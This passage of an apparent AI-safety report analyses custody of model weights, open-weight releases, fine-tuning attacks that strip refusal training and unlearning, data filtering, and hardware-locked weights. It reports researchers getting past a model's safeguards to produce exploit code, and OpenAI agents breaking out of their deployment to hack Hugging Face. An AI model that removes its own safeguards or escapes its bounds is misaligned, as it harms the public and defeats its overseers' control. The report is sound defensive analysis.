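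A developer that can't see how a copy is used also has weaker versions of the other powers, because it can't learn that the copy needs correcting or trace harm to the person who caused it. A sale divides the powers between two companies. The buyer controls and sees the use, while the seller can still send corrections, which take effect only if the buyer installs them. In a redeployment the firm keeps all four powers, though it may use them less, for example if a business customer insists that nobody log its data.

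Anthropic had to use the last two powers three days after it launched Fable 5. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using them. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to a company statement quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both products for everyone.

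The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In response, Anthropic trained a better classifier, which blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

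The suspension probably did little to keep this skill from attackers. Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. But because Anthropic held the only copies of the suspended model, it was able to withdraw the product worldwide, fix it and put it back. The fix was a new classifier outside the main model, so a copy of the model stolen in mid-June would have had neither the old classifier nor the new one.

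### Leaks and thefts so far

In the best-known early leak, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA language model on the forum 4chan as a file-sharing link, about a week after Meta offered them to approved researchers in February 2023. Meta sent takedown requests, but by then people all over the world had copies. In January 2024 a compressed version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The file carried a watermark, which can help a company trace a leak but can't bring the file back.

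In both cases the developer chose to share the weights with outsiders, so the weights were only as secure as those outsiders kept them. The same weakness appeared in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers. Intruders used stolen internal credentials early in the month. On 23 October attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they used that access to reach the company's development systems, as Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

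The intruders reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report on a Chinese news site, specifies that these included the weights of unfinished models. This is a confirmed breach of custody, but a much smaller loss than the theft of a finished frontier model. Those customers had entrusted their files to Fireworks, which had entrusted some of its machines to another company. The second break-in began at that company, which a customer might never have heard of even after vetting Fireworks carefully.

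The intruders may have wanted access keys rather than weights. 杨 describes the attack as "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal the keys to hosted models and resell the access. Google's security researchers had warned a week earlier that some victims were running up bills of more than $100,000 in a day. The advantage of stealing a key instead of the weights is that the victim pays for the chips. But the model stays on the host's machines, where the host's filters and caps still apply, and the host can cancel the key. Stealing the weights makes more sense for someone who wants to escape those limits or build a rival product.

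### Releases that nobody can reverse

When a developer publishes weights, it gives up custody deliberately and permanently. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for misuse to make it as dangerous as they could. Zhang reports that the resulting model came within 1.2 percentage points of a leading closed OpenAI model on a test of practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology, and that the best models on the test were within five points of estimated human expert performance. The researchers concluded that the release could add to the biological capabilities of open models, though they expected the addition to be marginal, and OpenAI published the weights.

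That judgement may well have been right, but OpenAI can't revise it. If somebody finds a new way to get dangerous help from gpt-oss, the company can publish a warning or a better model, but it can't suspend the old one for 18 days while it trains a classifier. The larger gpt-oss model also fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so people who have a copy don't need much equipment to run it.

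On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced that its GLM-5.3 model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During those two weeks, only selected security partners could use the model's most sensitive abilities. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as its public reason for such a delay, as quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

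Z.ai then published the weights. The company's *GLM-5.3* page (2026) on Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in a month by early September. Some were surely repeat downloads, so the number of holders is unknown. The page also listed 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones. One of the compressed versions, Unsloth's *GLM 5.3 GGUF*, comes with instructions for running the model on the user's own machine. If Z.ai deleted its page, these versions would stay up until somebody removed each of them, and copies on private drives would remain even then. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people use or modify the model after release.

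A two-week delay can still be useful if defenders spend it fixing software flaws. Z.ai reported that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws in open-source software, over 1,000 of them serious. Fixing a flaw stops every copy of every model from exploiting it on updated systems, so this is one of the few preparations that keeps working after release. But two weeks is very little time to repair software worldwide, and attackers need only find the systems that nobody has updated.

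People disagreed about how dangerous the release was. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) quotes a warning from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". It also reports that American and British government institutes tested another leading open model, Kimi K3, which did not achieve the most severe kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks. The strongest closed models achieved it on about 20 with their safeguards off. This result is less reassuring about GLM-5.3 than about Kimi K3, because GLM-5.3 scored 54% to Kimi K3's 32% on the same benchmark in Z.ai's own tests. The leading closed models scored 77% and 78%.

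### Which safeguards assume a developer in control

Three months after the GLM-5.3 announcement, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a guide to managing such releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies which procedures from an earlier set for advanced AI safety work only while the developer controls the deployment. For models of intermediate risk, the earlier procedures relied on checking customers' identities, restricting what goes in and out of the hosted service, and overseeing where and how people use the model. A developer that publishes the weights loses all three, along with the ability to roll back a release.

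Tse and colleagues look to safeguards applied before release or by other parties afterward. Before release, developers can filter the training data and train the model to refuse harmful requests, although the next section shows how much these measures differ in durability. After release, developers can ask hosting sites to check users and remove dangerous versions. They can also release a repaired model, but it helps only those who choose to install it. Watermarks may help investigators trace a copy, but a determined holder can remove them. Hosting sites have limited control because people who upload modified versions often leave out the original restrictions on use.

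In their framework, Tse and colleagues also want developers to set a lower danger threshold for open models, and to judge a model by the most that a well-resourced holder could get out of it. The operator of a hosted service can exclude users, but anyone can download a published model, including teams with as much money and skill as the developer. One such team can strip out the safeguards and upload the result for people who couldn't have done the work themselves.

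Tse and colleagues recommend full release only if the remaining risk is acceptable for both the original model and versions that people might retrain for malicious purposes. In the terms used earlier, that calls for a model bound with a stated budget. They cite GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release, which is weaker evidence than a demonstration that tampered versions would be safe. Three of the eight contributors work for Z.ai, so they were also describing their own company's conduct.

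They argue that each company that adapts, hosts or deploys a model needs its own internal controls, because the developer's controls do not transfer with the weights. But they consider it an open question who is responsible when somebody modifies a published model and does harm with it.

### What it costs to run a copy

Someone who steals or downloads a model escapes the operator's computing cap but still has to pay for chips, which is a serious obstacle for the largest models. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, guessed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos might have about 8 trillion parameters in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an Interconnects post from the week the model was announced. He roughly estimated that serving a model of that size would take on the order of 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day. He warned readers not to treat his figures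 as ground truth, and Anthropic has not published the model's size.

The arithmetic behind the estimate is easy to check. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. At one byte per parameter, 8 trillion parameters take up 8,000 gigabytes:

8,000 ÷ 80 = 100 chips

This leaves no room for the data the model stores about the text it is processing, so a real system would need somewhat more. The weights would need 200 chips at two bytes per parameter, or 50 at half a byte. A hundred chips running all day use 2,400 chip-hours, so Lambert's $10,000 implies a rental price of about $4.17 per chip-hour. Running the model all year at that price would cost about $3.7 million. An intelligence service or a large criminal group could afford that, but most individuals could not.

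Lambert adds that outsiders know little about the software and tools Anthropic built around Mythos. A thief who took the model without them would have to write substitutes. Lambert concludes that such a model would strengthen the best attackers without giving every teenager a superweapon. That seems right for a model of this size in its first months.

The obstacle is much smaller for GLM-5.3. Its 753 billion parameters, at half a byte each, take up about 377 gigabytes. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so one is enough, and it costs about $800 a day at Lambert's implied price. GLM-5.3 is a mixture of experts, which means it uses only some of its parameters, 40 billion, for each word fragment. This saves computing but not much memory, because the next fragment may need any of the others. Someone willing to wait can use fewer chips by keeping most of the weights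 in cheaper, slower memory.

ControlAI's proposed compute licence might cover a copy of the larger model. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at two-byte precision, so Lambert's hundred chips would be almost exactly at the licence's limit. A server running GLM-5.3 would be at less than a tenth of it.

The cost of running a given level of ability tends to fall for several reasons. Engineers find ways to round the weights more coarsely with less loss of quality. Newer chips have more memory, so 42 of Nvidia's 192-gigabyte B200s could replace Lambert's 100 chips. Developers also get more ability out of the same number of parameters. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but further training alone more than doubled its score for exploiting software flaws. Lambert estimates that open models usually take 6 to 18 months to match a closed one. A cost barrier that protects the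 public from a stolen model this year may therefore do little against a smaller open model the year after next.

### How well companies keep custody

Deployment bounds protect the outside world only while the operator keeps custody of the model, so a safety case that relies on them also needs an argument about theft. The usual yardstick is the set of five security levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), which are defined by the attackers that each level should be able to stop.

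| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate resources behind one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
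| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, years, $1 billion |

A claim about custody thus needs a stated budget, just as a model bound does. These budgets may also go out of date, because they assume that skilled attackers are scarce and expensive, and models that can find and exploit flaws by themselves make that skill cheaper. The same models can help defenders, but a developer that met level 3 in 2024 would need new tests to show that it still does.

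Developers' public statements put them in the middle of the scale at best. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 Security Standard in May 2025, it aimed to stop organised criminals but not states that singled the company out. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended roughly level 2 for models that could substantially help with biological or cyber attacks, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Nevo and colleagues thought that level 5 was out of reach in 2024, and that companies would need help from national security agencies to achieve it. No leading developer claimed in 2025 that it could keep its weights from a determined major power.

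Even good custody wears thin over time. Suppose the chance that a company loses a set of weights is 5% each year. That figure is an assumption chosen for illustration, since nobody has enough data to measure the real one. If the years are independent, the chance that the company still has sole custody after five years is:

0.95^5 ≈ 0.77, or 77%

If a company has a 5% risk each year of losing custody of a model's weights, the chance that it still has custody is 77% after five years and 60% after ten. If it shares the weights with two hosting partners, and each of the three has the same independent risk, the five-year figure drops to 46%. To be 95% sure of keeping custody for five years, a single holder would need to cut the yearly risk to about 1%. A stolen model loses some of its value as newer ones overtake it, but its knowledge of how to make a pathogen remains.

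The same calculation shows how much theft can matter to a safety case. The limit given earlier was a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. With a 5% yearly chance of theft, the stolen copy alone would reach that limit if its chance of causing such an event were just two in a million. A developer that can't argue for a figure that low has to improve its custody or put a bound on the model itself, because careful work on the five bounds in its own data centre would not reduce the risk from a stolen copy.

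### Losses that custody does not prevent

A competitor can reproduce much of what a model can do without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends a hosted model many questions and trains another model to produce similar answers. The imaginary firm's customers could do this through ordinary accounts. Every answer would pass the output filter, and no single request would look wrong. The new model is neither a copy nor a modification of the old one, so a bound on every copy of the old weights doesn't cover it, and none of the firm's five bounds applies to it.

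The filter has some effect, because the new model can't learn directly from answers the firm has blocked. It can still learn general skills such as reading code and planning, and its owner can add the rest. Distillation works better with the original model's reasoning, the intermediate working it writes before it answers, so developers often hide it. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers at the security firm Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's service that let them move this reasoning between models, which could have made distillation cheaper.

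It is unclear how much distillation contributes to the progress of open models. Lambert thinks it helps them keep up on benchmarks somewhat, though not necessarily by much. Account limits and monitoring for unusual patterns of questions can slow distillation, but a company that sells a model's answers can't avoid giving customers material to train on.

Custody also doesn't stop an AI from breaking the bounds of its own deployment. OpenAI still had all four of an operator's powers when its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It acknowledged the escape within about a week, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

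Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks for open models because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The July incident fits that view in that it began at a closed developer. But OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew about them, because they ran on machines it controlled. With a published model, only the person running the misbehaving copy could have stopped it, and Hugging Face would have had to find that person first.

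Hugging Face did benefit from an open model during its investigation. Axios reports that the company turned to GLM-5.2 after guardrails kept leading American models from helping.

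## Bounds trained into the weights

A limit trained into a model's weights remains there when someone steals, buys or downloads them. But the new holder can keep training the model and may remove the limit. Developers have four main ways to build a limit into weights: they can train the model to refuse certain requests, make it unlearn a subject, harden it against retraining, or keep hazardous material out of its training data. In experiments so far, keeping the material out has lasted longest, though researchers disagree about how much that advantage matters.

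### Refusal training

To train refusals, a developer collects requests that the model should decline, writes suitable answers, and adjusts the weights until the model is most likely to respond with answers like these. Many developers add a round of reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Refusal training changes what the model tends to write when someone asks about nerve agents, but leaves in place most of what it had already learned about them from its original training text.

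Anyone who holds a model's weights can use fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, to undo bounds trained into them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before the company released it. Their version refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and answered hard science questions as well as before.

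Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its guardrails have appeared since its release, and that Hugging Face hosts thousands of such versions of open models. Someone who downloads one of these doesn't have to remove the guardrails themselves. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also accidentally weaken a model's safety training.

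### Unlearning

Unlearning targets the knowledge itself. One widely tested method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. On text about the unwanted subject, RMU trains the model to push its activations towards a random pattern, so that later layers receive no useful information. On other text, it trains the model to keep the activations close to their old values. Circuit breaking, a similar method, trains the model to turn the activations for unwanted text at right angles to their original direction. Both methods change the weights, so every copy of the model answers questions on the subject badly.

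RMU's effect is strong at first but fades quickly under fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested RMU on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Before any fine-tuning, the treated models predicted medical text much worse than models that had hardly seen any, but the gap closed almost immediately once fine-tuning on medical text began. Rathi and Radford think that models aren't organised in a way that allows a single ability to be removed after training. RMU probably disrupts access to the knowledge more than it destroys the knowledge, and a small amount of training is enough to restore access.

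Further training can remove a bound even when it doesn't concern the forbidden subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that circuit breaking meant to block dangerous biology quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles.

Developers of such methods often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), gives a much lower figure for tests by outsiders, in which the best methods last for several hundred steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights based on a small batch of text.

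### Training against retraining

Some developers try to train the weights to be harder for an attacker to exploit. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sorted fifteen such methods by how they hinder the attacker. Most are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. In one common design, the training program makes a temporary copy of the model, runs a short simulated attack on it, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Other methods train the weights so that any change towards harmful answers also damages the model's general ability. The attacker then gets a model that complies with harmful requests but answers them poorly.

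All fifteen methods rely on an assumption about the attack, such as how long it lasts or how far it moves the weights. The developer has to fix that assumption before release, and the attacker decides afterwards how much to train the model. Zloczower and colleagues therefore tested the simplest response, which is to keep training. They applied six of the methods to four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and ran one kind of attack at three intensities, for a total of 72 runs. Each run trained the model on 9,000 harmful examples three times.

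In all 72 cases, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Meta's Llama 3.1, at the highest intensity, the six protected models finished with harmfulness scores within 0.013 of the unprotected model's. However, one method kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models, and in several runs the model became harmful only as it lost general ability. Most of the methods only delayed the increase in harmfulness, even though the attacker did nothing more sophisticated than continue the attack.

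### Leaving the material out

The first three methods all start with a model that already has the knowledge. Filtering the training data avoids that problem, because a model learns only what its training text leads it to learn. If nothing in the text explains how to make a virus spread more easily, training does not store that information in the weights. Anyone who later obtains the weights then has to teach the model the subject rather than recover knowledge it already has.

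O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). They began with 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons and had a language model extract the key terms. A program then searched the training data for those terms and flagged about 8% of the documents. The strict filter dropped all of the flagged documents, including a good deal of harmless biology. In a looser version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and put back about half. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

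O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. Anyone who always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

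The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $140 at the rental price implied by Lambert's estimate for Mythos. It used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training.

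O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps isn't many, and that anyone equipped to run 100 could probably run thousands. They think the training text may be harder to get than the chips. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. No one knows how much of it an attacker would need.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved that missing information can't by itself guarantee slow relearning. They also found that the measured advantage of O'Brien's filtered models can disappear when the attacker prepares differently. A modification budget therefore has to account for the attacker's skill as well as computing hardware and training text.

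### Newer filters on small models

Dropping whole documents also discards useful text, since an article about farming may contain just one paragraph about disease. Rathi and Radford instead kept each document and replaced only the medical words with a blank marker that the model didn't learn to predict. At 1.8 billion parameters, the resulting model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they dropped whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. These comparisons measure the model's medical knowledge at release, not how much computing an attacker would need to teach it medicine.

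Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put each sensitive subject into its own removable block of the network. Training on virology text, for example, always adjusts the virology block and only sometimes adjusts the shared part. The developer can then delete the block, which leaves roughly the model that filtering out virology text would have produced. When the researchers labelled only half the training text, a plain filter let much of the unwanted subject through, while the blocks absorbed more of it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a related method when some labels are wrong.

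A developer could publish the reduced model and keep the full one for approved customers. This would bound the published copies, but anyone who stole the full file would have every block, so the developer would still have to keep that file secure.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the text that a filter removes. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on removed medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The model also got worse at biology, the field closest to medicine, but by much less.

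| Experiment | Largest model | Effort spent on undoing the filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, whole documents | 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million tokens | The model still resisted relearning |
| Rathi and Radford, single words | 1.8 billion | Enough to match an unfiltered model on medical text | 13 times as many tokens as after RMU |
| Roland and colleagues, removable blocks | 5 billion | About 0.5 million tokens | Resistance close to that of filtering, and stronger in larger models |
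| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering plus reverse steps | 1.03 billion | Enough to match an unfiltered model on medical text | 2.09 million tokens, against 0.10 million with filtering alone |

Glarou and Jaggi's method multiplied the training needed for relearning by 20, but the amount was still tiny. Their largest model trained on about 20 billion tokens, and an attacker could restore its performance on medical text with about 0.01% as many. When they continued the attack, the model also lost its advantage over one with word-level filtering on medical questions. Roland and colleagues describe their test as modeling a limited adversary, and they expect anyone with more data or computing power to recover part of the removed capability.

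In all three 2026 experiments on filtering, the effect at release or the gap over unlearning grew with model size. If that continues, filters will work better on large models than these results suggest. But GLM-5.3 is more than 100 times the size of O'Brien's models. Larger models also learn more from each example, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether they will need more thorough filtering. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at their two largest sizes, and they measured how well those models predicted text rather than what they could do.

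### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In their worst-case study of gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues played the role of an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build such a model from scratch. For biology, they trained the model on expert material and improved its use of a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in competitions.

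The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On long written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the expert baseline. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one of the company's own biology tests, where it scored one point higher. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was about level with o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points ahead of the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

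The cybersecurity training achieved little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and the model couldn't complete any of the simulated networks without hints. The unmodified model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools and giving up too soon, which had little to do with hacking.

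These results compare the model with others available in August 2025, and the researchers didn't give rival open models the same treatment. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could add up to a serious danger.

### Why one filter worked and another seemed not to

OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's training data. It reused the filters for hazardous material from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test whether the cut mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

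This seems to contradict O'Brien and colleagues, but the two teams used quite different methods. Half a dataset probably still contains most of the facts, because scientific writing is repetitive. A technique described in 100 papers would still appear in about 50. O'Brien's strict filter, by contrast, removed every document with enough of the listed terms.

O'Brien and colleagues also made a proper comparison between filtered and unfiltered models of the same design, trained on the same number of tokens. The two OpenAI models were separate products, so their other differences could easily hide a modest loss of biology knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) raises a similar problem with Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences trained without certain viral genomes. Fine-tuning on those genomes improves some of its dangerous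 abilities, but without an unfiltered version for comparison, it is hard to say how much the filter achieved.

The difference in tests may also have mattered. O'Brien's tests required the model to recall facts, whereas some of OpenAI's required it to find an error in a procedure, where good general reasoning can make up for a missing fact. The gpt-oss comparison is therefore decent evidence that halving the biology data does little, but weak evidence about thorough filtering. Wallace and colleagues suggest attackers may not gain much by restoring the biology data, but they didn't test this with the documents their hazard filters had removed.

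How well filtering works also depends on what the developer wants to remove. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text and found that the models sometimes resisted hostile prompts less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. Rudeness, for example, doesn't require any particular knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that filters have worked better on whole fields of science than on narrow topics within them.

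### What a filter can't keep out

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked each one with and without a scientific abstract that contained the answer. With the abstract, the models trained on filtered data did well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so the researchers recommend combining it with filtering. But when they fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, none of the defences worked.

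This matters less if the user could have read the abstract themselves. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a search tool which helps the model would also help a person directly. But someone has to know what to search for and which results to believe. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and they suspect the same is true of models, though they know of no direct test on large ones. If they are right, a filtered model would still be less useful to a terrorist than an unfiltered one, even if both had a browser.

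Cybersecurity is a harder case than biology. A programmer looking for a flaw to fix reads code much as an attacker does, so a filter that removed this skill would probably leave a model that writes insecure software. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that two abilities may be impossible to separate by any method when they overlap heavily.

If gpt-oss failed because it managed time badly and used tools clumsily, then ordinary progress on those weaknesses would make it a better hacker, and no filter on hacking material would prevent that. GLM-5.3, released a year later, was much better at finding and exploiting flaws.

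Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome enough to deter people. If the weights are published, developers have to deter everyone who could fine-tune the model and upload the result, since others could then download it.

### Measuring the worst case

A model bound is a claim about the worst that a holder could do within a budget. Suppose S(m(w), e) is the score that the weights w achieve on some dangerous task after modification m, in surroundings e. The number that matters is:

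A = the highest S(m(w), e) for any e in E and any m that costs at most c

An ordinary test measures only the unmodified weights in the tester's own set-up. Apart from random error, its score can't be higher than A, and it may be far lower. Testing after deliberate modification adds cases, and the best score among them is a closer estimate of A. On OpenAI's written biology questions, this raised the estimate from zero to above the expert baseline. The estimate may still be too low, because someone may find a better attack. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a committee of the Canadian parliament that current tests can reveal danger but "cannot show" that a system is safe.

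Testers can narrow the gap by trying harder. Wallace and colleagues list several things that might have produced higher scores, including more varied training data and better tools. Casper and colleagues point out that most tests cover only fine-tuning, but people also compress models and merge them with others, and either change can weaken safety training. They knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning attacks before release.

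Evaluators need to define the attacker's budget as carefully as the score. Zhang proposes describing the imagined attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A sum in dollars covers only one of these. A biologist with $10,000 and a year may get more out of a model than a programmer with $1 million and a week, because the biologist can tell which answers are wrong.

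### One result stated in full

The main result of *Deep Ignorance* can serve as an example. A properly stated version would be something like this:

*After fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens of relevant text, at a cost of about 34 chip-hours, the strictly filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model still scored below the unfiltered one on WMDP-Bio questions. This is an average over four attacks of the kinds tested, with the model answering from memory and without documents or tools.*

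The ability is answering WMDP-Bio questions. The budget is 34 chip-hours, a large collection of suitable text, and the skill to run the training. The surroundings contain only the bare model, with nothing to look things up in.

The statement covers only four of the modifications that the budget allows, not all of them as a model bound would. Rosati and colleagues' result shows that this difference matters in practice. The statement also applies only in unusually narrow conditions, since almost anyone who can fine-tune a model also has a search engine, and O'Brien's own test with abstracts shows that the limit fails in that setting.

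We can also infer little about weapons from the statement. Multiple-choice questions test only a small part of what making a weapon requires, and a model could do badly on them and still help with planning or laboratory technique. The models were also weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered version got about half of the standard questions right, and didn't turn them into chatbots. A stronger model might relearn the subject faster, or work out more of it from the harmless biology left in its training data.

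Finally, the budget depends on how hard the text is to get. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but withheld the documents their filter removed. Anyone with a similar collection could skip the most expensive part of the attack and pay only for the chips.

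## Tying the weights to approved hardware

An attacker can train a limit out of the weights, and a thief who copies the weights escapes any limits built around the deployment. Encrypting the weights so that they run only on machines that enforce the developer's limits might avoid both problems. The limits would still be outside the model, but a copy would be useless on any other machine. This would shrink E, the class of environments in which anyone can run the AI.

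### How a machine gets the key

Encryption scrambles a file with a key, a random number that is usually 256 bits (32 bytes) long. An encrypted 140-gigabyte weight file looks like noise to anyone without the key, and no computer could try all 2^256 possible keys. The developer then has to guard the 32-byte key instead of the 140-gigabyte file.

That is enough for a file in storage. Running the model is harder, because the chip has to multiply the real weights. Mathematicians know how to compute on encrypted numbers directly, but their methods have been far too slow for large models. So the key has to reach the machine, which may belong to a stranger. Confidential computing is the usual way of getting it there:

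1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate key server.
2. As the customer's machine starts up, its hardware computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each piece of software. Changing one byte of the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The key server sends the machine a random number. The chip signs this number and the fingerprints with a private key that its maker put inside it. The signed report is an attestation, and the random number proves that it is not a recording of an older one.
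4. The server checks the signature against the chipmaker's records and the fingerprints against a list of approved software. If everything matches, it sends the key in a form that only the protected part of that machine can open.
5. The chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory, which the machine's owner and operating system can't read, and runs the model.

The fingerprints determine which limits still apply when the weights are moved. If they cover only the chip's own software, the lock ties the model to a type of chip, and the holder can still leave out the output filter. If they cover everything that runs alongside the model, the holder can't remove the filter without losing the key. Of the five bounds on the imaginary firm's code checker, the computing cap, the tool allow-list and the output filter are software, so the lock could keep them in place in another building. It could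 preserve only part of the network isolation, since the software could block outside connections but couldn't stop somebody from carrying the answers out on a memory stick.

A developer can shut down a copy of a model on someone else's machine by letting its permission to run expire. For example, the key server could grant permission for 24 hours, and the approved software could erase the weights from memory unless a new permission arrives. Disconnecting the machine from the network doesn't help the holder, because the renewal can't arrive. The chip needs a clock that the holder can't stop, or it can count arithmetic operations instead of hours. Short permissions let the developer withdraw a model quickly, but a broken key server would take every customer offline within a day.

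### Aguirre's proposals for chips

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) calls for hard caps on the computing used to train and run AI, enforced partly by security features in the chips. His chapter *How to not build AGI* describes several things such chips could do for a "governor", by default the company that sells the chips.

The governor could check a chip's location by timing its replies to signed messages. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,500 kilometres away, allowing for the round trip. Slow networks only make a chip look further away than it is. The check fails if somebody extracts the chip's private key, because another machine can then answer in its place.

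A chip could also carry a list of the other chips it may connect to. This limits the size of a cluster, and therefore the size of the model it can train or run at a useful speed. Finally, the governor could license a fixed amount of computing at a time, after which the chip would need new permission. Aguirre points out that if each licence covers a small enough amount, the governor could turn a model off by withholding the next one. He argues that phones already use similar hardware to reject unapproved operating systems and to lock themselves after a theft, and that the relevant AI chips have what a first version would need.

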